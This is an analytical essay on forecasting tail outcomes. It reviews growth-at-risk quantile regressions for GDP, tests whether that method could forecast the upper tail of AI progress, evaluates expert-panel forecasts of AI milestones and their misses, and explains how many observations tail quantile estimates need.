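The upper quantiles are stable because two effects cancel out. When conditions tighten, the centre of the distribution falls and its width grows. A simple example in Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, has a normal distribution whose mean falls from 0 to −2 while its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The table adds the two tail averages and corrects a misprint in their 95th percentile:

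| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.65 | −5.29 | −3.64 |
| 95th percentile | 1.65 | 1.29 | −0.36 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 5%) | −2.06 | −6.13 | −4.06 |
| Expected longrise (best 5%) | 2.06 | 2.13 | +0.06 |

Both distributions are symmetric, yet the lower tail moves ten times as far as the upper one. The asymmetry in *Vulnerable Growth* therefore doesn't require a skewed distribution at any moment. Adrian and his co-authors reproduced it with a simpler model, in which shocks are normal but their mean and variance depend on financial conditions. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* attributes it to the economy switching between a calm regime with high growth and a volatile one with low growth.

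Adrian and colleagues also tested how the method would have done in the past. They estimated it on data up to 1992, forecast 1993, added a quarter, and repeated this up to 2015. The quantiles were almost the same as those from the full sample, even though the early estimates included no data from the 2007–09 crisis. Forecasts that used current conditions were often more accurate than forecasts that ignored them, and rarely less accurate. But the test used revised data, which forecasters didn't have at the time.

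### How much the data can support

Financial indices move with the rest of the economy, so a link between such an index and later growth doesn't prove that financial data contain extra information about growth. In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the financial information from the rest. They calculated a "global factor", the common movement in a large set of economic and financial series, and a "financial factor", the common movement in the financial series that the global factor doesn't explain. They then forecast growth from 1984 to 2019 with and without the financial factor. Adding it hardly improved the forecasts, and all their models gave the downturn of early 2008 a low probability.

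They also measured how precisely US data from 1975 to 2019 determine each feature of the distribution. Only the mean was estimated well. The expected shortfall and the probability of a recession both changed over time, but little of that movement remained after they removed the effect of the mean. Shifting a distribution of fixed shape up and down with the mean would therefore have given nearly the same tail, which is a serious objection to a method designed to show more than the mean.

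Even the direction of the skew depended on a few years of data. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues couldn't tell whether US growth was skewed towards unusually good or unusually bad quarters when they included the late 1970s, but it was clearly skewed towards bad ones when they left those years out.

The United States has had few financial crises, so the team assembled data for 13 advanced economies. In an average year, 3.7 of them were in a banking or currency crisis. No financial variable was an important predictor of growth or its volatility in more than a handful of these countries.

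Carriero and colleagues questioned whether quantile regression is necessary for this purpose. Their alternative is a vector autoregression, a standard forecasting model in which each variable depends on recent values of all the others. Its five variables are GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the central bank's interest rate and the Chicago index. The size of the random shocks changes over time, so the model can widen its forecast range in turbulent periods.

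They compared the methods on forecasts from 1985 to 2018, using the GDP figures available at each date. The differences in pinball loss for the 5th percentile, and in the joint score for a quantile and its expected shortfall, were not statistically significant. The autoregressions were somewhat better at forecasting the centre of the distribution. The tail scores were probably this close because a model of the mean and variance is estimated from every quarter, while the 5th-percentile line depends mostly on the few quarters near it.

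The original asymmetry was also weaker in this comparison. For quantile regression with a four-quarter horizon, expected shortfall varied 1.5 times as much as longrise in the full sample, but only 1.2 times as much in real-time forecasts. With a one-quarter horizon, the real-time ratio was 0.8, so the upper tail moved more. Part of that movement was probably estimation error, because the 5th- and 95th-percentile slopes changed much more than the others as new data arrived. In another check, adding a few years of data changed the index's slope at the 75th percentile from about −1 to about 0.1.

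The estimated quantiles can also cross. Each comes from a separate regression, so nothing forces the 95th percentile to stay above the 75th. In one of the real-time exercises by Carriero and colleagues, it fell below the 75th in two periods. No distribution has crossed quantiles, so the curve fitted to them can't match them all, and the shortfall and longrise calculated from it become unreliable.

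### The defence and later refinements

In a comment published with *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Nellie Liang, who had worked with Adrian on growth-at-risk, argued that the critics had used the wrong test. A crisis needs both a shock and a vulnerable financial system, and financial variables can show how much damage a shock would do even though they can't predict a shock such as a pandemic. Liang also objected that the global factor already contains financial information, which makes it harder for a separate financial factor to add anything. When Liang removed from the Chicago index only the part that an index of real activity could explain, the slope on the remainder was still steeper at the 5th percentile than at the median.

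Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A regulator can use the index to judge whether risk is higher than usual, even if other data contain the same information. But anyone who claims that financial markets have foresight has to show that market data add information that other data lack. The estimates also remain uncertain despite Liang's reply. Mark Gertler, the other commentator, pointed out that the United States had had only one major financial crisis since the Second World War.

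Historical data provide some support for the method. Coe and Vahey (2020) studied data from 1875 to 2017 in *Financial Conditions and the Risks to Economic Growth in the United States*. Taking financial conditions into account more than doubled their estimated probability of negative growth in the year after the 1929 stock market crash.

*Growth-at-Risk is Investment-at-Risk* (Amburgey and McCracken, 2023, revised 2025) provides stronger evidence. For forecasts up to the end of 2019, they used the data available at each date, including reconstructed early versions of the Chicago index. Adding the index significantly reduced pinball loss for the 5th and 10th percentiles of GDP growth. It made forecasts of the 90th and 95th percentiles slightly worse, though not significantly.

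Amburgey and McCracken then asked which part of GDP the risk comes from and found that it was mostly investment. Just before the 2008 recession, they forecast one quarter ahead that if GDP growth fell into its worst 5%, investment would shrink at a rate of about 70% and consumption at about 7%. The index also improved one-quarter-ahead forecasts of the upper quantiles of investment growth, so a predictor that doesn't help forecast the upper tail of a total may still help with one of its components.

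*Machine-learning Growth at Risk* (Adrian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single index with a method that selects predictors from a large set of economic and financial series. Its simulations showed that such methods do poorly in the tails when observations are scarce, so the paper forecasts industrial production, which is measured monthly and whose growth has a correlation of 0.75 with GDP growth. Financial variables still predicted the lower tail after controls for many other variables, as did labour and housing market variables. Financial conditions also helped somewhat to predict unusually strong growth, but the useful predictors were different, so a model of the lower tail can't simply be reversed to forecast the upper one.

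### How institutions publish the results

The International Monetary Fund popularised growth-at-risk in 2017, and other institutions adopted it. The term usually means the 5th or 10th percentile of predicted growth, but Liberty Street Economics uses it for expected shortfall, so a report that uses the term needs to define it.

*Assessing macro-financial risks* (Iseringhausen, 2026) describes the growth-at-risk model of the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund. The fund estimates quantile regressions on 11 countries and applies the results to all 21 members. As predictors, the model uses current growth, a measure of market stress, and a measure that combines asset prices, credit growth and interest rates. The paper charts the 5th and 95th percentiles of growth by country and shows how much each predictor contributes to the 5th. It also gives the probability that each economy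 will shrink over the next four quarters.

The fund centres these distributions on the European Commission's forecast instead of its own model's, and takes only the spread around it from the regressions. This is sensible when another forecaster has better information about the likely outcome, but the published tail then depends on both the Commission's forecast and the regressions.

Iseringhausen warns that two episodes, the global financial crisis and the European debt crisis, largely determine the estimates. The model also assumes that a given change in conditions has the same effect in every country. It misses risks that markets haven't priced in, such as a sudden loss of confidence in AI companies' prospects.

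### A hypothetical version for AI

The following design is hypothetical. Let H(t) be the longest 50% time horizon that any AI has reached by quarter t. The outcome is its growth over the next half-year, measured in doublings:

y = log₂ H(t + 2) − log₂ H(t).

The line for the 90th percentile would be

90th percentile of y = a + b × (doublings over the last half-year) + c × (predictor).

The forecaster knows H(t), so multiplying it by 2 to the power of this percentile gives the 90th percentile of the future time horizon in hours. The table compares the design with the GDP original:

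| | GDP | Hypothetical AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | GDP growth | Doublings of the time horizon, or points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Predictors | Current growth and financial conditions | Recent growth, plus training compute, investment or the share of research done by AI |
| Horizon | One or four quarters | Two quarters |
| Sample | 172 quarters (1973–2015) | 16 quarters (2023–2026) |
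| Tail of interest | Worst 5% | Fastest 10% |

There are plausible reasons to include each predictor. More training compute allows larger training runs and more experiments, and investment pays for future compute. Progress may speed up if AI does a larger share of the research, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

That uncertainty could produce the reverse of the GDP result, with the upper tail moving and the lower tail nearly still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy use of AI in research raises mean progress from 1.5 to 2.3 doublings per half-year, and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1. If progress is normally distributed, the 95th percentile rises from 2.3 doublings to 3.9, while the 5th stays at about 0.7. Starting from 40 hours, the 95th percentile would rise from about 200 hours to about 600, and the 5th would remain a little above 60. A report that gave only the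 mean would not show most of this change.

Such an effect is hard to estimate with so little data. If the sample starts with GPT-4 in early 2023, it has 16 quarters. Measuring the outcome requires two later quarters, and measuring the predictor, recent growth, requires two earlier ones, which leaves 12 observations. These overlap, and only six cover separate half-years.

Carriero and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for when ordinary quantile regression becomes unreliable. The measure is the number of observations times the share in the tail, divided by the number of coefficients. If it is below about 15 to 20, analysts should use special methods for extremes. The GDP regressions score about 2.7. The AI version, with 12 observations, a 10% tail and three coefficients, would score 0.1 × 12 / 3 = 0.4. Matching even the GDP figure would take about 20 years of quarterly data.

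With 12 observations and three coefficients, the fitted 90th-percentile line would pass through three of the observations and have at most one above it. The 95th- and 99th-percentile lines would have none above them and would be identical, so the regression couldn't distinguish a one-in-20 outcome from a one-in-100 outcome.

### Where the analogy with GDP fails

The Chicago index rises in bad times and falls back afterwards, so credit conditions in one decade resemble those in another, whereas the candidate predictors for AI have mostly gone up. If training compute and investment both grew at steady rates, their logarithms would be straight lines over time, and no regression could separate their effects from each other or from a time trend. Using their growth rates removes the trend, but if growth is steady, those rates have almost no variation from which to estimate the effects.

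When a predictor keeps rising, nearly every forecast also lies outside the range of past data, where quantile lines are more likely to cross. Suppose x measures AI's role in research and has so far ranged from 0 to 2. The fitted median is 0.6 + 0.3x doublings, and the 90th percentile is 1.2 + 0.1x. Within the data, the 90th percentile is above the median. The lines meet at x = 3, and at x = 4 the median is 1.8 while the 90th percentile is 1.6. Analysts can force the lines to stay in order, but this removes the contradiction without adding evidence about what happens at x = 4.

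The record time horizon also grows less regularly than GDP, because it stays flat until a better model appears and then jumps. If a company delays a release from the last day of March to the first day of April, growth moves from one quarter to the next even though the technology is the same. Monthly data, which helped with industrial production, would mostly add months with no growth.

Measurement error is large compared with the growth itself. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles about 1.7 times in half a year. METR's error is a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction at both the start and the end of that period. Some of the fastest half-years in the data would therefore be fast only because of error. An overestimate of H(t) also increases measured growth before quarter t and reduces it afterwards, so the regression could make it look as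 if slow progress tends to follow fast progress, even if it doesn't.

The choice of scale matters more here than for a single forecast because the regression treats every doubling since 2023 as equivalent. Doublings between 2 and 30 minutes, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, were probably easier than later ones, but they would make up a good part of the sample. Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index aren't equivalent either.

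A forecaster could get more observations by pooling AI companies, as the European fund pools countries, and estimating one set of slopes for all of them. But leading companies use similar chips and learn from each other's methods, so five companies wouldn't provide five times as much information as one. The useful predictors also differed across the 13 economies, so one set of slopes may not suit every company.

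An AI forecaster would mainly want the upper tail, where the GDP evidence is weakest. The upper quantiles of GDP growth barely responded to financial conditions in *Vulnerable Growth*, and the index didn't improve forecasts of them in Amburgey and McCracken's real-time tests. Tight credit can stop a factory from being built, but easy credit can't make an economy grow much faster than its workers and machines allow. AI research may have no similar limit if AI does more of the work. Forecasters can therefore apply the method of the GDP studies to AI, but the results don't show whether the upper tail of AI progress is stable too.

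### A smaller version

With so few data, a model of the mean and spread is more realistic than separate quantile regressions. It could take its centre from an expert panel's median, as the European fund does from the Commission, and let one predictor widen or narrow the distribution. The analyst would have to set a starting assumption about the strength of that effect. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues initially assumed that most predictors have little or no effect, and changed that assumption only where they found good evidence in the data. With 12 observations, this approach would probably leave the spread almost constant. That would accurately reflect how little the data show, but the result would hardly differ from an ordinary forecast with a fixed spread.

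Forecasters could still start collecting the evidence now. Each quarter, they would record the predictors and publish two 90th percentiles for the next half-year, one that responds to current conditions and one that doesn't. After enough half-years, they could compare the average pinball loss of each to see whether using current conditions had improved the forecast of the upper tail.

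## Expert panels: how their upper tails are built and how they have fared

Analysts can't yet estimate the upper tail of AI progress from historical data, so most published tails come from panels of people. Panellists usually state a few percentiles near the middle of their forecasts. Analysts then choose a curve to extend each forecast beyond those percentiles and a rule for combining the forecasts, and both choices affect the tail. Enough questions have now resolved to give a first idea of how well such forecasts have done.

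### What lies beyond the 75th percentile

Murphy and colleagues run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey in which experts usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a quantity. The researchers fit a beta distribution to each expert's answers if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one. They then pool the experts by taking a weighted average of these distributions. Everything above an expert's 75th percentile comes from the fitted distribution's formula, and the researchers warn that their results may be less reliable there.

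One LEAP question shows how much the formula can matter. For global private investment in AI in 2030, the median expert's three percentiles were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. Someone who held exactly these views could have any of these upper tails:

| Curve | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Average of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | $650 billion | $870 billion | $790 billion |
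| Lognormal (a bell curve in logarithms) | $710 billion | $1,080 billion | $950 billion |
| Power law above the median | $1,090 billion | $2,960 billion | $2,870 billion |

The gamma and lognormal curves come within $10 billion of all three stated percentiles, and the power law matches the median and the 75th percentile exactly. We therefore can't tell from the expert's answers which curve is right, but the average of the top 5% is more than three times as high under the power law as under the gamma.

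LEAP has asked for a more extreme point at least once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a question on when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each be worth $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Asking for the 5% point directly avoids fitting a curve, but the answer is useful only if experts can tell a 5% chance from a 2% one.

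The tail also depends on who answers. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people Murphy and colleagues invited but 8% of respondents, so the researchers doubled the lab staff's weight to 16%. Reweighting made little difference to the main results. An extreme percentile is more sensitive to who answers, because a 5% chance in a pooled distribution can come from every expert giving 5% or from one expert in twenty being certain.

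LEAP scores percentiles with pinball loss and awards prizes for accuracy, but Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

### Three different 75th percentiles

LEAP's charts show how the experts' medians spread out at each date, and the paper warns that these bands are not confidence intervals. A reader can find three different figures that all sound like "the experts' 75th percentile":

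| | Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | AI-discovered share of new US drug sales, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile of the experts' medians | 40% | 50% |
| Median of the experts' 75th percentiles | 35% | 43% |
| 75th percentile of the pooled distribution | 46% | 54% |

The first row shows disagreement and the second individual uncertainty. The pooled figure is the highest because it combines them. Across all the LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement, so a chart that shows only the spread of medians leaves out about half of it.

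One LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. This is a forecast share of panellists, but the paper as first released described it as a 23% chance that the world would look most like the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that exactly 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, yet would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

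### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Suppose one expert thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2040, and another thinks the same of 2050 to 2090. An analyst can average their probabilities for each date, as LEAP does, or average their dates for each probability:

| | First expert | Second expert | Average of probabilities | Average of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
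| 10th percentile | 2031 | 2054 | 2032 | mid-2042 |
| Median | 2035 | 2070 | 2040 | mid-2052 |
| 90th percentile | 2039 | 2086 | 2082 | mid-2062 |
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Averaging the dates removes the early tail. The combined forecast assigns zero probability to arrival before 2040, even though the first expert is certain of it.

Averaging probabilities makes sense when experts hold rival theories and one is probably right, but it works less well when each expert has different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two experts each find independent evidence that justifies a probability of 80%. Together their evidence justifies 94%, but the average is still 80%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite proof that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. If AI experts were individually well calibrated, their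 averaged forecast would tend to be too wide and its upper tail too heavy.

A third option is to take the median expert's probability for each date. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI for AI Impacts, prefers this, though with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. The median of the probabilities and the median of the dates give the same curve, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. But the median can fail to reflect the views of a large minority, as it did when the survey gave a median probability of zero for full automation within ten years.

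### What happened to a stated 90%

Adamczewski also checked how well the curves in earlier analyses of the survey matched what respondents had said. Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability. The original analysts fitted a gamma distribution, which has only two parameters and so generally can't pass through three points. They chose the parameters that minimised the squared errors in probability.

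That penalty is the same for a move from 50% to 55% as for a move from 94% to 99%, although the second cuts the chance of a late arrival by a factor of six. When the curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, with odds 777 times those the respondent had stated.

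This was one of the worst fits. The typical fit was acceptable, but Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. A logarithmic penalty, which weights large errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily, avoided the worst of them. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

None of these changes made much difference to the combined forecast. Replacing the mean probability with the median changed it far more. For every milestone he plotted, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, so it gave early arrival a lower probability. For someone interested in fast progress, how the analyst combined the answers therefore matters more than the type of curve.

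The wording of the question can matter as much. In the original analysis, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 when the survey asked about machines doing all tasks, but in 2116 when it asked about all occupations. Respondents also gave later forecasts when they were given a year and asked for the probability than when they were given a probability and asked for the year.

The curve had a small effect in the 2023 survey, but that result doesn't carry over to LEAP's far percentiles. Half of the survey's respondents stated their own 10% and 90% dates, so the curve mainly filled the gaps between known points, while LEAP's curves have to extend the forecast beyond the 75th percentile.

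### A tail inside a scenario

A panel survey can also cover unlikely outcomes in two steps, by asking first how likely a scenario is and then what would happen in it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for the US economy. Their summary for general readers, published under the same title by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 560 people who answered between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

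In the "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. Their median forecast for GDP growth up to 2050 was 3.5% a year under this scenario, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. Their 80% interval for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario ran from 1.0% to 7.0%.

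For a single economist with exactly these views, and an equal chance of growth falling above or below the interval, the probability of rapid progress followed by growth above 7% is 14% × 10% = 1.4%. If growth that fast were impossible in the other scenarios, 7% would be the 98.6th percentile of the whole forecast. Few people could state such a percentile directly, but many could estimate the two probabilities used to calculate it. An error in either estimate would carry through to the result. Raising the scenario's probability from 14% to 28%, for example, would double the chance of growth above 7%.

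If we treat the medians as means, the rapid scenario adds only 0.2 percentage points to the headline growth figure of 2.5%, because growth in all the other cases has to average about 2.3%.

The lower end of the interval, 1.0% growth in the rapid scenario, is well below the economists' forecast for the economy overall. Some economists mentioned war, social collapse and large numbers of people leaving the workforce. So the upper tail of AI capability isn't the same as the upper tail of growth. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about growth mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve.

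### Four results that forecasters thought unlikely

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives some evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities they had given to four AI results that then occurred:

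| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so any one of these results would be weak evidence of a bad forecast. The four together look like much stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, and the domain experts' would be about 1 in 500.

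But the results are not independent, because better language models make all four more likely. In the extreme case, the Olympiad result would never occur without the other three, and the probability of all four would equal that of the Olympiad result alone, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The real figures lie somewhere between independence and this extreme. The superforecasters' upper tail still looks too thin, but the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

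The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned variables that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

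The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Sarma and colleagues also caution that people who are well calibrated when forecasting a benchmark score next year may be poorly calibrated when forecasting human-level AI decades away. They cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

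### Medians for the end of 2025

A survey run by the AI Digest had better results over a shorter period. Epoch AI published an analysis of its 421 forecasters, who predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025:

| Question | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
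| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, but this would happen fairly often by chance, since seven fair coin tosses give five or more heads 23% of the time. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each miss. The forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath but about half the true figure for revenue.

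The revenue forecasters started from an outdated number, but this explains only part of the error. Combined revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within a year, which from that base would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

The survey's forecasters also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecast was 30% for the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks going from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it to high. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both ratings.

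These are all median forecasts, so they provide little evidence about the tails. But Epoch AI found one clear mistake at the upper end, where some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82. A forecaster who overlooks a ceiling can make the upper tail too long, even when the median is accurate.

The respondents weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated revenue by a wide margin.

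When a panel answers can matter as much as who is on it. The 15 forecasters who answered the forecasting website Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gave a median of 65.7%. Even their 25th percentile, 52%, was well above the outcome of 40.7%. LEAP's median expert, who answered in mid-2025, gave 31%, with a 75th percentile of 41.3%, just above the outcome.

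The starting point probably explains part of the difference. The Metaculus question opened in December 2024, around the time OpenAI's o3 model raised the reported record from 2% to 24%. LEAP told its experts that the best score in Epoch AI's own tests was 19%. A 22-point jump suggests much faster progress than a best score below the earlier reported record.

### Forecasts for 2030 that came true in 2026

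Several of LEAP's longer forecasts have already been overtaken. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from LEAP, where he is a panellist himself, with 18 months of progress. The table combines his figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's:

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
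| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Best score on the same test by the end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030 | 20% chance | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

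The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, and people had solved only one of them when LEAP asked about them. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve another by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

The upper tail of the median expert's forecast failed on FrontierMath. For AI's score at the end of 2027, that forecast's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 38%, 55% and 70%. A beta distribution fitted to these figures gives a score of 94% or more only about a 1% chance, yet AI reached that score 15 months early. The result was much less surprising under the pooled distribution, which would give it a higher chance because a quarter of the experts had medians of 70% or more. This favours pooling, despite the theoretical objection that it makes forecasts too wide.

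LEAP's official result for FrontierMath may differ from 94%. Epoch AI corrected errors in many of the problems in June 2026, but LEAP's rules call for a new test on the April 2025 version if the problems change, and errors in that version could lower the score. The Millennium Prize question may not have an official result for several years, because formal validation could take that long.

Experts also underestimated how soon AI would complete longer software tasks. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, their median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

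Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described an especially rapid path to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic as well. His own forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

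### Counting the misses fairly

A natural test of a panel is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. About half of outcomes should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and about a quarter above the 75th. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published these figures for LEAP. It has said that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, but one question can't show how often outcomes fall inside the panel's ranges.

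Todd graded his own LEAP forecasts on five outcomes. Three fell inside his intervals, and the other two showed much faster progress than he expected, including on FrontierMath, where he had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. If the intervals were LEAP's usual 25th-to-75th percentile ranges, three out of five is about right. But coverage doesn't measure the size of a miss, so it can be good even when the tail is much too short.

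The list of LEAP forecasts that AI has already overtaken is also biased. A record score can't fall, so a forecast for the end of 2030 can turn out to be too low as early as 2026, but nobody can know that it was too high until 2030 ends. The early results will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than the final ones, even if the panel is well calibrated. Questions that have reached their closing date, such as those for the end of 2025, give a fairer sample.

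Even a fair sample may contain only a few separate surprises. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with those on the other three benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. Forecasters can also share a mistake. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many panellists did the same, their forecasts would have been too low on many benchmarks for the same reason.

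A coverage report could allow for correlated misses by grouping related questions. If ten mathematics and programming scores all pass their 75th percentiles after one advance in training, the report should show ten misses but treat them as little more than one piece of evidence about calibration. It should also show how far each outcome exceeded its percentile.

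## How many observations a tail estimate needs

Few AI forecasts have resolved, and past data for estimating the upper tail are just as scarce. Part of this difficulty would remain even if the pace of AI progress never changed and every observation came from the same distribution, because extreme outcomes are rare and most observations carry little information about them.

### The standard error of a sample quantile

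If an analyst estimates the τ-quantile from n independent observations, the variance of the estimate in large samples is

τ(1 − τ) / (n f²),

where f is the height of the density curve at the true quantile. In the tail the curve is low and observations are far apart, so being one place out in the ranking means a large error in the value.

With 26 observations from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated median is 0.25 standard deviations, and that of the estimated 95th percentile is 0.41. The true 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and a 95% interval around it runs from 0.83 to 2.46, which spans the 80th percentile to beyond the 99th. If the tail follows a power law with a tail index γ of 0.5, the standard error at the 95th percentile is about 43% of the quantile's value.

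A sample of 26 is realistic, since Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data had 26 AIs. The AIs' time horizons rise over time, so an analyst would have to study deviations from the trend instead of the raw values. Those deviations aren't independent, because successive frontier models share methods and often a developer. If the 26 AIs behaved like 13 identical pairs, the standard error at the 95th percentile would rise from 0.41 to 0.59. Testing each AI on more tasks makes each measurement more accurate but doesn't add any AIs to the sample.

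Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that needs many observations beyond the quantile. A sample of 26 has, on average, only 1.3 observations beyond the 95th percentile. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, suggest a minimum of about 30 beyond the quantile, which means a total of 300 observations for the 90th percentile and 600 for the 95th. In their simulation with 200 observations from a very heavy-tailed distribution (γ = 1), the normal approximation was still poor with 40 observations beyond the quantile and became adequate only with 60.

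The analyst will also usually underestimate the tail, and occasionally overestimate it by a lot. Under the definition of a quantile used here, the sample 95th percentile of 26 observations is the second-largest value, which falls below the true 95th percentile 62% of the time.

Many analysts measure uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data and repeats the calculation on each. Chernozhukov and his co-authors warn that the ordinary version fails for extreme quantiles. No resample can contain a value larger than the largest observed, and with 26 observations, 64% of resamples have the same maximum as the original data.

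### How far the largest observation reaches

Whatever the shape of the distribution, it takes 29 independent observations to have 95% confidence that the largest exceeds the true 90th percentile. Each observation has a 90% chance of being at or below that percentile, so all n are at or below it with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 0.05 or less when n is at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) uses this formula to plan how many samples of armour to test.

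| True quantile | Chance that the largest of 26 observations exceeds it | Observations needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 94% | 29 |
| 95th percentile | 74% | 59 |
| 99th percentile | 23% | 299 |

With fewer than 59 observations, an analyst cannot give an upper limit for the 95th percentile at 95% confidence without assuming something about the tail, but can still give a lower limit. With 26 observations, for example, the fourth-largest value is a lower limit for the 95th percentile at 96% confidence.

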